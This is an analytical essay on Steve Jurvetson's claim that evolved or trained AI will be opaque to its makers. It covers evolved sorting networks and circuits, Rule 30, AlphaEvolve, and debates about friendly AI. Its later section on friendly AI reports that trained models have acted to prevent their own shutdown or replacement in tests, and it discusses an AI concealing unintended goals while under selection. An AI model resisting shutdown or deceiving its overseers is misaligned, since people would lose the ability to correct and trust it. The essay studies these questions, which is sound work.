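# Steve Jurvetson on evolved and trained AI that its makers cannot understand

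## Who Jurvetson is and what he argued in 2006

Steve Jurvetson is a Silicon Valley venture capitalist. Since the mid-2000s he has argued that people will evolve or train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) rather than design it, and that its makers will therefore not understand how it works inside. His argument rests on the difference between these methods. Engineers who design a system, such as ordinary software, specify its parts and know what each part does. Engineers who evolve or train a system choose a starting point, a measure of success and a procedure for improvement, then let the procedure run.

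By his own account, Jurvetson finished a Stanford degree in electrical engineering in two and a half years and worked at Hewlett-Packard, which fabricated seven of his chip designs. He also began a doctorate on neural networks and how to run them on parallel machines, as he recalled in This Week in Startups' *Legendary VC Steve Jurvetson looks ahead at neutral networks, Tesla, nuclear power* (2025), but never completed it. In 1995 he joined the venture firm that became Draper Fisher Jurvetson (DFJ), and he later co-founded another, Future Ventures. He has financial interests in AI. In 2014 he backed the AI chip company Nervana, and O'Reilly's *Steve Jurvetson*, a speaker profile, records his seat on its board and its sale to Intel in 2016. Mythic, which makes analogue chips for neural networks, names him as its first investor and a current director. He has also been a director of SpaceX since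 March 2009, and SpaceX and its affiliates guarantee about $20.2 billion of AI infrastructure leases, according to Business Reporter's *IPO-bound SpaceX's board is stacked with Musk empire loyalists*. It is not obvious how these interests would affect his views. Saying that nobody understands a product could make it harder to sell, but an investor might also welcome the conclusion that nobody can reasonably demand such understanding.

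### How evolution and training produce a system

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method modeled on natural selection. It starts with a set of candidate solutions, usually random, and scores how good each one is. It keeps the best candidates, copies them with small random changes (mutations), scores the copies and repeats. Many versions also combine parts of two good candidates.

In a simple example of this loop, the candidates are strings of six bits, and the score is the number of 1s. In each generation the two best strings survive, and each produces one copy with a single bit flipped at random.

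| Generation | Strings, with scores | Best score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 010010 (2), 110100 (3), 000100 (1), 101010 (3) | 3 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 110100 (3), 111100 (4), 101010 (3), 001010 (2) | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 111100 (4), 111101 (5), 101010 (3), 111010 (4) | 5 | 4 |

In generation 1, flipping the third bit of 110100 helped. Flipping the first bit of 101010 hurt, and the damaged copy then dropped out. Two strings tied for second place, and a coin toss kept 101010. The flips happen regardless of whether they help, so all the progress comes from selecting which strings survive.

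It is easy to see why 111101 scores well here, because the score is the number of 1s. But suppose the string encodes a program of several hundred instructions, and the score is how often the program gives the right answer. The same loop can find strings that score well, but the person who ran it then has a working program with no explanation of why its instructions work together.

Some evolved results are less opaque. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* describes Eureqa, an evolutionary program that Hod Lipson and Michael Schmidt, then at Cornell University, presented in 2009. Eureqa starts with random combinations of building blocks such as plus, minus, sine and cosine, and alters the terms until it reaches the formulas that best fit the data. It rediscovered laws of Newtonian physics from the motion of a system of pendulums. A physicist can read the answer because it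 is a formula with perhaps a dozen parameters. Opacity therefore depends a good deal on a result's size and what it consists of, not only on whether it evolved.

Training a neural network works differently. The network is a program made of many simple connected units, usually in layers. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, that determines how much influence its signal has. Each unit combines the weighted signals it receives and passes the result on. The standard training method compares the network's output with the right answer, calculates whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions.

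Suppose a network has one weight, *w*, which multiplies its input. If the input is 2, the right answer is 3 and *w* starts at 0.5, the output is 1 and the squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4. The slope of that error with respect to *w* is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, so increasing *w* slightly will lower the error. With a step size of 0.1, *w* rises by 0.8 to 1.3, the output becomes 2.6 and the squared error falls to 0.16. An evolutionary algorithm would instead have tried random changes to *w* and kept the ones that helped. The difference hardly matters with a single weight, but with millions of them, knowing the useful direction for every weight at once is a huge advantage.

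Jurvetson groups training with evolution and lists neural network training among the ways engineers have imitated biology. The biological comparison is loose, since ordinary training has no population and no blind variation. The important similarity for his argument is that people write the procedure and the score in both cases, but not the solution. The slope in the example shows which way to move a weight, but not what the weight is for.

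### The essay and its longer version

Jurvetson published the argument in July 2006 as a one-page essay, *Technology Design or Evolution?* (2006), in MIT Technology Review. He asked how anyone would build a really complex system, such as an AI that exceeded human intelligence, and answered in roughly five steps:

1. Design offers predictability, efficiency and control. Engineers understand the subsystems and can reuse them elsewhere. But designed systems break easily, and so far they have conquered only simple problems.
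2. Evolution shows that a simple procedure, repeated across time and space, can build up complexity that is robust and well adapted. Biological evolution is the only "existence proof" that an algorithm can produce complexity beyond that of its antecedents.
3. Evolved systems suffer from "subsystem inscrutability". Their makers may know how the process works without knowing how the result works internally, so the result is a black box defined by its interfaces, meaning what goes in and what comes out.
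4. Engineers therefore cannot easily improve the insides of an evolved system. They cannot divide it into parts without serious reverse-engineering, or hope to transfer a part to another evolved system until they understand how the parts connect.
5. A smart AI that people evolved would be an "alien intelligence", and understanding it might take as much effort as science now spends on the human brain.

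Jurvetson supported the claim about inscrutability by citing a sorting program that the computer scientist Danny Hillis had evolved, and Stephen Wolfram's idea that some processes have no shortcut and must run step by step.

An existence proof for evolution leaves open whether design could also work, so Jurvetson's case for evolution over design relies heavily on his claim that design has solved only simple problems. His only evidence for that claim was a comparison of Microsoft's code with the human genome. He was more careful about opacity, writing that makers "will not necessarily understand" an evolved system and that shortcuts "may never be discovered". He called it a "grand engineering challenge" to combine evolution and design while keeping some control, and said that the answer was not yet clear. In 2006, he therefore left open the possibility that someone would find a way to use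 evolution without opacity.

Jurvetson posted a longer version on his blog, free of the magazine's word limit. In it he hoped for an element of control "or even a bias toward friendliness", which touches on the debate about friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals are and stay good for humans. He also predicted that people would probably let the code keep improving rather than stop to reverse-engineer the intermediate stages. He reasoned that code can probably evolve much faster than living things reproduce, and that an explanation of any one version would be of little use. This prediction is about incentives, so it could hold even if it were entirely possible to understand the code.

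Some of the best objections came from commenters on that post. One proposed forcing the search to work through interfaces that people had defined in advance, which would give clues about what the result was doing but narrow the range of possible solutions. Another suggested evolving separate modules, such as a visual pattern matcher and a language parser, and joining them with ordinary programming interfaces, so that engineers could reuse the modules and watch what passed between them. Jurvetson was interested in the first proposal but wondered whether the search would still be powerful enough if the designer had to lay out the whole architecture beforehand. He also expected evolution to cross any partition that was not completely rigid. Neither the original essay nor the exchange in the comments provided numbers to settle how much capability engineers must give up to get a readable structure,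 which would have to be determined by experiment.

A third reader asked how the US aviation regulator would view an evolved machine as the pilot of a passenger aircraft. Jurvetson joked that airlines already rely on an evolved system, the human pilot, and that the regulator had seen the need for a backup, the co-pilot. People do trust brains that nobody can explain, because of track records and redundancy. But human pilots resemble one another, so a century of experience with some of them is a guide to the rest, whereas an intelligence as alien as the one Jurvetson described would have no such record.

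### The comparison with the human genome

Jurvetson wrote in the magazine that Microsoft Word is larger than the human genome. In the blog version, the program is Office 2004. He gave the arithmetic in a separate post, *How inspirational are the information systems of biology?* DNA has four letters, so each takes two bits, and he put the genome at 750 megabytes. His own minimal installation of Office took up 486 megabytes. By these figures the genome was larger, and he needed to compress it to make it smaller than Office.

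The literal claim is still wrong with better figures. The human genome is usually rounded to 3.1 billion base pairs, which comes to 775 megabytes. *The complete sequence of a human genome*, which reported the first gapless version in 2022, gives 3,054,815,472 base pairs of nuclear DNA, or about 764 megabytes. The Mac edition of Office 2004 requires 570 to 610 megabytes of disk space, according to a Microsoft installation note (2004). Word is only one program in that suite, so the magazine's wording is harder to defend than the blog's.

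Compression helps less than Jurvetson supposed. He thought simple Huffman coding could fit the genome into 486 megabytes, which would require shrinking it to about 1.27 bits per letter. But Huffman coding works by giving shorter codes to more frequent symbols, so it saves almost nothing when each of the four letters makes up between 20 and 30 per cent of the text. Methods that exploit long repeats do better, but a fair test would then compress Office as well. Office also contains more than code, including several stock photographs in the sample documents that are listed in the credits in Microsoft's note.

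He also estimated that counting only the useful parts of the genome would shrink it to 60 megabytes. That figure depends on what counts as useful. *Evolution could encode the brain in DNA*, a LessWrong post, gives two common measures. The first counts DNA that natural selection has conserved across mammals, which is about 8.2 per cent of the human genome, or 63 megabytes, close to Jurvetson's figure. The second counts DNA that is biochemically active, which is about 80.4 per cent, or 614 megabytes, slightly more than Office.

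If he is right that the useful genome is the smaller file, its size shows how compact the starting instructions of an evolved system can be, but not how complex the finished organism is, because the genome does not contain the organism. The biologist PZ Myers made this objection to a similar calculation by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, in Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*. Myers argued that the genome holds a set of molecular tools and some regulatory logic, and that the brain takes shape during development, through interactions between cells. Jurvetson came to say much the same, writing in 2010 that the brain is grown rather than "installed" from DNA like Microsoft Office.

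So the comparison is between a seed and a finished product, and file size is a poor measure of how hard a problem is. Computer vision provided much better support for his point about design in 2012, six years after the essay. That year, a team under Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a contest to classify photographs from a database of 1.2 million images, and its trained network far surpassed every other AI approach, according to Scientific American.

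### From the artefact to the process

Researchers had found neural networks hard to understand before Jurvetson wrote about the problem in 2006. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a network to steer a Humvee by training it to copy his driving from camera images of the road. After a few minutes of training, he would let it drive. One day the vehicle swerved as it approached a bridge, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel. According to Scientific American, he found the cause only after extensive tests of how the network responded to different images. It had been using the grass at the roadside to tell which way the road ran, and this method failed at the bridge. The story supports Jurvetson because Pomerleau did not know what the network he had built and trained had learned. It also counts against a strong reading of Jurvetson's argument, because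 Pomerleau was eventually able to explain the failure by testing the network from the outside.

Jurvetson's contribution was to turn this opacity into a general thesis about engineering, which he took further in a talk at Google in 2010. He wrote in the talk's abstract that as people design for evolvability, "the locus of learning shifts" from the artefact to the process that created it. A team may be unable to explain the network it has trained, but it learns which data, scores and settings will produce a better one. He applied the same idea to companies, arguing that leaders can adopt a process that encourages innovation more easily than they can dictate what it produces. In the essay he had written that shortcuts might never be found, but in the abstract he wrote that there is "no mathematical shortcut" for taking apart a neural network or an evolved program, and he offered no new evidence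 for this stronger claim.

The talk coincided with an event of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems. A participant there, whom Jurvetson quoted but did not name, objected that evolution cannot reach a target more complex than the selection pressure, so anyone who can specify the pressure might as well design the result directly. Jurvetson granted the point for small cases such as a sorting program, where the test and the result are about equally complex. He rejected it for an AI that learns through senses in the real world, because the world would then supply a pressure as rich as the one that shaped living things. This answers the objection, but it also means that the makers choose less of the pressure as it grows richer. Jurvetson accepted this when he called the case that interested him "transcendent, and by definition, out of control", though he had not shown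 this loss of control and had only made it part of the definition.

In the same discussion he argued that if there are no shortcuts, a self-improving AI could improve only "the process – not the product", and each new version would still need time to develop. He concluded that people need not fear a "hard take off", a sudden runaway in capability. How reassuring this is depends on how long each version takes to develop, and the absence of shortcuts sets no minimum time.

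Since 2006, Jurvetson has discussed trained machines in many interviews, including ones with Joel Makower in *Silicon Valley's smartest guy deep learning and sustainability* (2015), Tim Ferriss in *The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts* (2018), and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab in *The difficulty with trying to understand how AI works* (2026). In the 2026 interview, he no longer hedges as he did in 2006.

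## Evolved sorting programs and circuits, the examples behind the argument

The only evolved program Jurvetson cited in his 2006 essay was a sorting program by Danny Hillis. Hillis had co-founded Thinking Machines, which built a computer with 65,536 processors, and he used it to evolve large populations. He published one sorting experiment in detail, but did not claim in the paper that the results were inscrutable. In later years, he spoke more loosely about sorting programs he had evolved and could not explain.

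### What Hillis evolved

Hillis (1990) evolved sorting networks in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares the numbers in two given positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. For three numbers, one such network compares positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. Given 3, 1, 2, the first step produces 1, 3, 2, the second produces 1, 2, 3, and the third changes nothing. The reason this always works is easy to explain. The first two steps move the largest number to the end, and the last step puts the other two in order.

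Short networks for 16 numbers are much harder to find. In 1962 Bose and Nelson had one with 65 comparisons and conjectured that it was the best possible. Others reduced the number to 63 in 1964 and 62 in 1969. Later that year Green found a network with 60, still the record when Hillis wrote.

Hillis evolved populations of 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations, and only the better-scoring half of each generation could reproduce. His best network used 65 comparisons, no better than the 1962 design. The populations got stuck on decent solutions, and most test cases were soon too easy to separate good networks from better ones. He then evolved the tests as well. Each member of a second population was a group of 10 to 20 lists to sort, and a group scored a point for every list that the network next to it got wrong. Difficult tests therefore spread, and tests that exposed a weakness shared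 by many networks multiplied. With this change, his best network used 61 comparisons, one more than Green's.

Hillis also gave the search a head start by giving every network in the starting population the same 32 comparisons that open most of the best human designs.

Hillis could be certain that a network worked without understanding how. Any network that correctly sorts every list of 0s and 1s will sort every list of numbers, so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 tests are enough to verify a network with 16 inputs. This kind of assurance depends on having an exact definition of success and few enough cases to check, and sorting has both.

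The claim that the evolved programs cannot be understood comes from Hillis's other accounts. In the comments under his 2006 post, Jurvetson quoted Hillis's book *The Pattern on the Stone*, in which Hillis suggests that technology's greatest achievement may be tools that let people "create more than we can understand". In an interview recorded in 2016, Web of Stories' *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, Hillis recalled evolving programs that sorted numbers much more efficiently than any he could write. He could see every line of code but could not tell a story that explained why that sequence of instructions sorted perfectly, and he thought there might be no such story. He compared this to the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose nervous system biologists cannot explain even though they know each of its few hundred neurons and how they connect.

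These programs may be the 1990 networks or closely related ones. Hillis also recalled that they improved a great deal once he evolved test cases against them, which matches the paper. But he did not list the code in the interview, so nobody else can use the interview to check whether an explanation exists. His testimony is good evidence that full access to a program's parts does not guarantee an explanation, but weaker evidence that no explanation was possible.

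### The chip that stopped working outside the room

In the same comments, Jurvetson told a story about researchers, whom he did not name, evolving algorithms on Xilinx FPGAs, chips whose internal wiring can be reset by software. One circuit outperformed all the others on the table but stopped working when the researchers took it out of the room to demonstrate it. After a major reverse-engineering effort, they found that it was using analogue effects and had coupled by radio to neighbouring cells "to borrow compute resources".

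The closest published match is an experiment at the University of Sussex. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a 10 × 10 corner of a Xilinx chip to evolve a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. It was supposed to output a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. Many people thought the task was impossible. The circuit had no clock or other timing component, and a signal crosses each cell in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones.

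Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that set what the cells did and how they connected. In each generation, Thompson loaded each of the 50 candidates onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones and scored its output voltage. The best circuit worked perfectly from about generation 4,100, and he stopped the run at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks.

Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered, and found that only 32 did. Some of those 32 had no connected path by which they could affect the output, yet performance suffered when he held them constant, in one case severely. He suggested that they acted through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. When he loaded the circuit onto a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect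 in the new region, and 100 more generations restored full performance.

Radio plays a much clearer part in another Sussex experiment. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes Paul Layzell's attempt to evolve oscillators, circuits that generate a steady repeating signal, from ten transistors on a custom board. Half of the 20 runs succeeded. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably, because they amplified radio signals from nearby computers, using the circuit board's tracks as an aerial. The scoring rewarded strong output, even noise, because evolution could not get started otherwise. Other circuits failed when someone unplugged the oscilloscope that was measuring them, and still others stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby bench was disconnected from the mains.

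Jurvetson's version seems to merge the two experiments. The Xilinx chip and the influential neighbouring cells match Thompson's circuit, while the radio reception and the dependence on one room match Layzell's. Thompson's circuit did not stop working when he moved it, and neither account mentions borrowed computing resources. Jurvetson may have heard about a third, unpublished experiment. But after he told the story again in 2010, someone sent him an article that appears to be Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits*, a popular account of Thompson's chip, and he recommended it. Stories in this field commonly change as people retell them. Jeff Clune, who helped collect dozens of anecdotes about surprising evolved results, told Software Engineering Daily (2018) that researchers pass them on by word of mouth without fact-checking, and that sometimes "you don't know if the fish has gotten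 a lot bigger".

The real experiments support Jurvetson's broader point quite well, since both produced circuits that exploited physical effects no designer had chosen. They give less support to the idea that such results remain impossible to explain. Thompson and Layzell published a follow-up analysis of the tone circuit in 1999. They drew the circuit as a logic diagram, monitored its power use, routed internal signals to outside pins, simulated it, rebuilt it from separate chips and examined its evolutionary ancestors.

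Thompson and Layzell found three working parts in the circuit. Whenever the input voltage goes high, the first two parts settle within 20 nanoseconds, and the whole circuit is then inactive until the pulse ends. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse, the output is correct for the pulse's length. Thompson and Layzell could explain how the second and third parts turn a brief oscillation in the first into a steady output. They could also explain why disturbing the unconnected cells upsets the timing, since those cells lie on or beside the paths of signals whose delays are critical. They could not explain how the circuit retains the length of a pulse while nothing in it is active. They guessed that charge was changing slowly somewhere in the chip, but neither the simulation nor the rebuilt version reproduced the effect.

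Even this incomplete explanation was useful. An engineer using the circuit would worry that it might suddenly misbehave after months of normal operation, which no short test could rule out. Because the circuit resets on every cycle of the input, Thompson and Layzell concluded that such a failure was very unlikely.

### Rule 30 and what irreducibility rules out

Jurvetson's theoretical support came from Wolfram's idea that some processes have no shortcut, which Wolfram calls computational irreducibility. Wolfram's best-known example is Rule 30, which updates a row of 0s and 1s. To get a cell's next value, look at the cell and its right-hand neighbour. If either is 1, the new value is the opposite of the left-hand neighbour; otherwise it is the same as the left-hand neighbour. Starting from a single 1, the first rows are:

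| Step | Row | Middle cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00000100000 | 1 |
| 1 | 00001110000 | 1 |
| 2 | 00011001000 | 0 |
| 3 | 00110111100 | 1 |
| 4 | 01100100010 | 1 |
| 5 | 11011110111 | 1 |

The middle column has no obvious pattern. If Rule 30 is irreducible, finding the middle cell at step one million takes about as much work as computing all the rows before it.

Other questions about the same process are easy to answer. From step 2 onwards, every row's pattern begins 1, 1, 0, and the rule makes the fourth cell alternate between 0 and 1 forever, starting with 0. Anyone can tell, without computing any rows, that this cell will be 0 at step one million. So even a process with no general shortcut can have features that people can predict and explain.

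The inference from irreducibility to opacity has a bigger gap. If an evolutionary search is irreducible, nobody can know which program it will produce without running it. But once the search has finished, the program is a fixed object that people can read, test and take apart, and the unpredictability of the search doesn't make any of this harder.

Irreducibility could instead apply to the finished program, so that nobody could predict its output without running it. But a sorting program's output is predictable, since it is always the input numbers in order. Irreducibility is also not unique to evolved systems. Rule 30, for example, can be described in two sentences, and any programmer could write it by hand.

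Wolfram's later work offers a better example for Jurvetson. In the Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?*, Wolfram starts with a rule, similar to Rule 30, under which every pattern dies immediately. He changes one entry of the rule at random and keeps the change if the pattern lives at least as long as before but still dies eventually. Someone could read every entry of the evolved rule and still have no better explanation of why its pattern lasts so long than the full run itself. Hillis seems to have felt the same about his sorting programs.

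Both remarks that Jurvetson rejected from the 2010 Santa Fe Institute event bear on these questions. One participant doubted that any natural process is "incompressible". Jurvetson offered Rule 30 as a counterexample, and a reader objected that a short formula that generates endless data is an excellent compression. Jurvetson agreed but said he meant compression of time, or whether anyone can reduce the effort of generating a given row. A process can have a very short description and still take a long time to run. Explaining a process requires something closer to the participant's sense of compression, a description short enough for a person to follow.

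The other remark was that anyone who can specify the selection pressure might as well design the result. Jurvetson accepted this for sorting, which was probably conceding too much. Checking whether a list is in order takes a line of code, but human designers needed seven years to reduce the number of comparisons from 65 to 60.

Jurvetson's best defence, which does not depend on irreducibility, is his 2006 claim that Hillis would have gained little general insight into evolved artefacts by reverse-engineering his program. Thompson's circuit partly supports this. The search took less than a month, a partial explanation appeared two years after the paper, and what remained unexplained concerned the physics of one type of chip. Most of the findings would not apply to another circuit, though the methods of analysis would. But Jurvetson's argument is that explanation yields too little for the effort,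 and someone with a good enough reason, such as safety, could still find it worthwhile.

### Evolved programs that people can read

The results of more recent systems have been much easier to explain. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced AlphaDev, which learned to write short sorting routines in assembly language, the basic instructions that a processor runs. AlphaDev learned by trial and error rather than evolution, but its makers likewise scored its attempts instead of giving it a solution. Its routine for sorting three numbers needed 17 instructions, one fewer than the human version. The human version finds the smallest of three numbers, A, B and C, after an earlier step has ensured that B is no larger than C, so comparing A with B is enough. Engineers read the new routines and added them to a standard library for the programming language C++.

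AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses evolution to improve programs. It keeps a population of programs, a language model rewrites some of the better ones, and an evaluator scores the new versions (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*). Its uses include scheduling work in data centres, speeding up matrix multiplication and designing circuits, according to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of scientific agents. Open systems have followed, including CodeEvolve, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025, *CodeEvolve*).

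The important difference from Hillis's method is that a language model proposes the mutations, rather than chance. A random change has no rationale and usually breaks the program. The model has learned from code that people wrote, so it proposes changes like those a programmer might make, in a language with named variables and familiar functions.

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 10,672 programs from 121 runs of four evolutionary coding agents, not including AlphaEvolve. They had a language model sort every edit into nine types, such as bug fixes and changes of architecture. A human who had not seen the model's labels also labelled a sample of 200 edits, and the two sets of labels matched exactly for 74.5 per cent of them. The most common type of edit was adjusting numerical settings. Structural changes were rarer but more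 likely to raise the score.

Much of the progress was quite ordinary. About 30 per cent of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. Pelleriti and colleagues also took 15 programs from the middle of runs and tuned only their numerical settings, using a standard method and 24 trials each. In 13 cases this matched or beat the final result of the full run.

Some difficulties remain even when the code is readable. On competitive programming problems, two of the four systems often produced programs that did well on the public tests but worse on hidden ones. In one case a program's public score rose while its hidden score fell by 1,610 rating points. Some evidence also supports Jurvetson's view that explanations do not transfer. The team repeated the exact prompts behind 36 breakthroughs ten times each and almost never got the same program again, although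 the new programs typically recovered about three-quarters of the original score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, describes them spending months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. Jurvetson predicted this in 2010, when he wrote that learning would shift from the artefact to the process.

All these searches selected for performance, not clarity, yet the results range from a circuit that its maker could only partly explain to a routine that can be explained in a sentence. Much of the difference comes from what each search had to build with. Thompson's search could use anything in the chip that affected a voltage, including effects that circuit diagrams don't show, whereas each instruction in a Python program has a defined meaning. Bird and Layzell thought that constraining evolution would make circuits more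 transparent but lose the advantages of unconventional designs. Jurvetson had the same worry about his commenters' proposals. AlphaEvolve has weakened that objection by producing many record results in ordinary code.

Language can't fully explain why AlphaDev's routines were easier to understand than Hillis's programs, because both were lists of simple instructions. Being able to compare AlphaDev's routine with a nearly identical human one also helped. The source of variation probably matters for the same reason, since a language model's edits, unlike random mutations, start from human practice. But the language model is itself a trained neural network, and its billions of weights are far harder to read than the programs it writes.

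## Whether an evolved intelligence could be kept friendly

People who cannot understand a system's inner workings might still be able to give it aims they can live with. In a short blog post, *Can friendly AI evolve?*, Jurvetson asked whether evolution would allow this. The post no longer has a date but probably comes from the second half of 2005, before the essay. A commenter had seen Jurvetson speak in June at Art of the Start, an event for entrepreneurs that included a panel of venture capitalists in 2005.

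Jurvetson asked whether the desire for self-preservation comes with intelligence or only with evolution. He suggested that it might be a low-level reflex that biological reproduction favours and intelligence doesn't need. If intelligence is an accumulation of order, a machine might care more about increasing order than about its own survival, and willingly give up its parts to make a better machine. But evolution repeatedly tests candidates and only some survive, and he wondered whether any intelligence could pass those tests without a survival instinct.

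### Selecting for selflessness

One reader proposed a "karma system" that would reward selfless behaviour and punish selfishness in the simulated world where the AI evolved. Jurvetson asked how anyone would define and apply such a score. If it measured only selflessness, he argued, it would not test whether the candidates were viable, and the population would die out once it had to compete in the real world. The most selfless human, for example, would consume no resources and soon die. If candidates also had to survive for some time, the survival instinct might return. He wondered whether billions of such tests would leave something like a "reptilian brain" at the deepest level of any design.

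This argument conflates surviving selection with having a survival instinct. Hillis's sorting networks descended from a long line of survivors, but they had no survival instinct, because a network could do nothing to avoid deletion except sort well. Selection favours self-preservation as a behaviour separate from doing the task only when candidates have other ways to last longer, such as hoarding energy or keeping people away from the off switch. The real world offers many such ways, so Jurvetson's worry is reasonable for an AI that has to fend for itself.

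*The Selfish Machine?*, a 2025 paper by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, uses domestic animals to answer Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who expects natural selection to make AI selfish. Hendrycks had argued that AI development meets the three standard conditions for natural selection: systems vary, some do better than others, and later systems inherit features from the successful ones. These conditions don't specify who does the selecting or what they want, and Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from reproducing, and many breeds became meek and obedient.

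The example of dogs also weakens Jurvetson's point about viability. A spaniel might not survive long alone in a forest, but it lives with people who feed it. An AI is in a similar position if its owners supply its electricity and decide which versions to copy.

Domestication in this sense does not guarantee safety. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Companies in a race might also neglect safety, though Boudry and Friederich note that aviation and nuclear power became safer under competition because customers and regulators demanded it. They concede that this may be harder to repeat with AI. Regulators know the main ways a reactor can fail, such as losing its coolant, whereas a general-purpose AI could fail in ways nobody has listed.

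Self-preservation could also arise without selection. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that it helps with almost any goal, since a machine cannot pursue a goal once it is switched off. Boudry and Friederich mention this argument but leave it outside the scope of their paper. If Omohundro is right, the answer to Jurvetson's question is that self-preservation can come from planning towards a goal, however the planner was made. In recent tests, some trained models have acted to prevent their own shutdown or replacement, often in scenarios that researchers built to check for this behaviour.

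### Yudkowsky on goals that splinter

Jurvetson posted in the thread a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who coined the term "friendly AI". It began, "Evolving Friendly AI looks impossible." Natural selection has a single criterion, how well genes reproduce. Yet humans have hundreds of drives, none of which matches it, and don't even have the concept of genetic fitness until they study biology.

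Yudkowsky's explanation was that selection works by correlation. It kept the drives that usually went with reproductive success in the environment where humans evolved. A taste for sugar led people to ripe fruit, and it persists now that it leads them to soft drinks. Selection could not have favoured a drive to maximise fitness over cruder drives that produced the same behaviour at the time. The difference appeared only when circumstances changed, and humans, who can now edit genes, feel no loyalty to the process that made them. He thought the same would happen under any method that selects by correlation, including evolution that people direct. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he recalls persuading an AI developer who admired evolutionary algorithms that one couldn't "just find the right fitness metric".

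AI researchers now distinguish the goal that people train a system for from the goal it learns, and either can go wrong. Layzell's experiment went wrong in the first way, because its score rewarded circuits that amplified radio signals instead of oscillating. Pomerleau's steering network had a sensible score but learned to follow the roadside grass, which worked until the car reached the bridge. Yudkowsky's objection is mainly about this second kind of failure, which a better score would not have prevented.

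Still, the human example doesn't justify "impossible". It shows that creatures don't adopt the criterion they were selected for as their own goal, but an AI may not need to copy that criterion exactly to be friendly. Dogs never acquired their breeders' goals, yet people live with them quite safely. Breeders can also watch for bad behaviour and change what they select for, which natural selection could not do. The human example is more worrying for a very capable AI, because it could, as humans did, create circumstances that none of its tests had covered.

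Breeding also shows that people can select for good behaviour in a system they cannot explain, which matters if, as Jurvetson claims, the makers of an evolved AI cannot understand it. Boudry and Friederich point out that breeders shaped animals and crops for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. They had failures, including potatoes that turned poisonous, but they didn't need to understand an animal's brain to make its descendants tamer.

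Unlike a dog, a capable AI might work out what its breeder is looking for, and could then behave well only for as long as the selection lasted. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI which hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, whose argument is about natural selection. It is less help to someone deciding whether to trust a particular machine, because the first unintended goal could come from the kind of mismatch Yudkowsky described. By Omohundro's reasoning, the machine would then have a motive to protect that goal, and someone who can judge the machine only by its behaviour would have trouble noticing it.

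As a remedy, Yudkowsky proposed an AI that rewrites its code by deductive reasoning, so that each new version keeps the current goal with a probability of nearly 100 per cent. The probability has to be that high because errors accumulate. If each rewrite has a 99 per cent chance of preserving the goal, and nobody corrects the failures, the chance that the original goal survives is about 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰) after 100 rewrites and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000. At 99.99 per cent per rewrite, it is still about 90 per cent after 1,000.

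Jurvetson replied that it was not obvious to him how friendliness would come out of self-modifying code, which he considered powerful but at risk of "getting out of control". His doubt about the source of friendliness slightly misses Yudkowsky's proposal, which was a way to preserve a goal, not to produce a friendly one. But that is also the proposal's weak point. A proof that a goal will last is valuable only if the goal is right to begin with, and it needs an exact statement of the goal, which exists for sorting but not for friendliness. Another reader in the thread added that people's goals conflict, so a system serving them all would have to judge and balance compromises. The proposal also requires code that someone, or the AI itself, can reason about deductively, and Jurvetson thought evolved systems would lack such code.

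In his last comment in the thread, Jurvetson quoted the psychologist Susan Blackmore on how humans evolved together with the ideas they imitate, and suggested that people might have to pass on such ideas through an AI's training environment. He wrote that it was perhaps naive to expect any AI to be friendly "out of the box", a view similar to his 2026 comparison of AI with a teenager.

### Drexler on intelligence without a will

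Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether an artificial intelligence had to be a being that people could befriend. He wrote to Jurvetson that intelligence is a property, like power or efficiency, and that asking what "the intelligence" will want is like asking about the temperament of a horseless carriage.

Drexler counted a system as intelligent if it produces innovative solutions to a wide range of problems, whatever its size or speed. By this definition global society is the most intelligent system known. It has engineered genes and sent probes into interstellar space, yet it has no single goal. He answered the objection that society is made of intelligent people with a second example, the biosphere. It produced solar collectors across whole continents and the human body, without any apparent desire even to preserve itself. He called both systems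 "ecological, not unitary", and concluded that people could develop powerful new forms of intelligence without having to trust any of them as they would a person.

The examples show that great problem-solving ability can exist without a central will. They are less reassuring about safety, because even if the biosphere has no goals, it is full of animals that fight for their lives, and its solutions include parasites and venom. An ecology of competing AI systems could recreate the conditions that worried Jurvetson. Drexler did not claim otherwise, and added that his argument did not rule out the standard danger scenarios.

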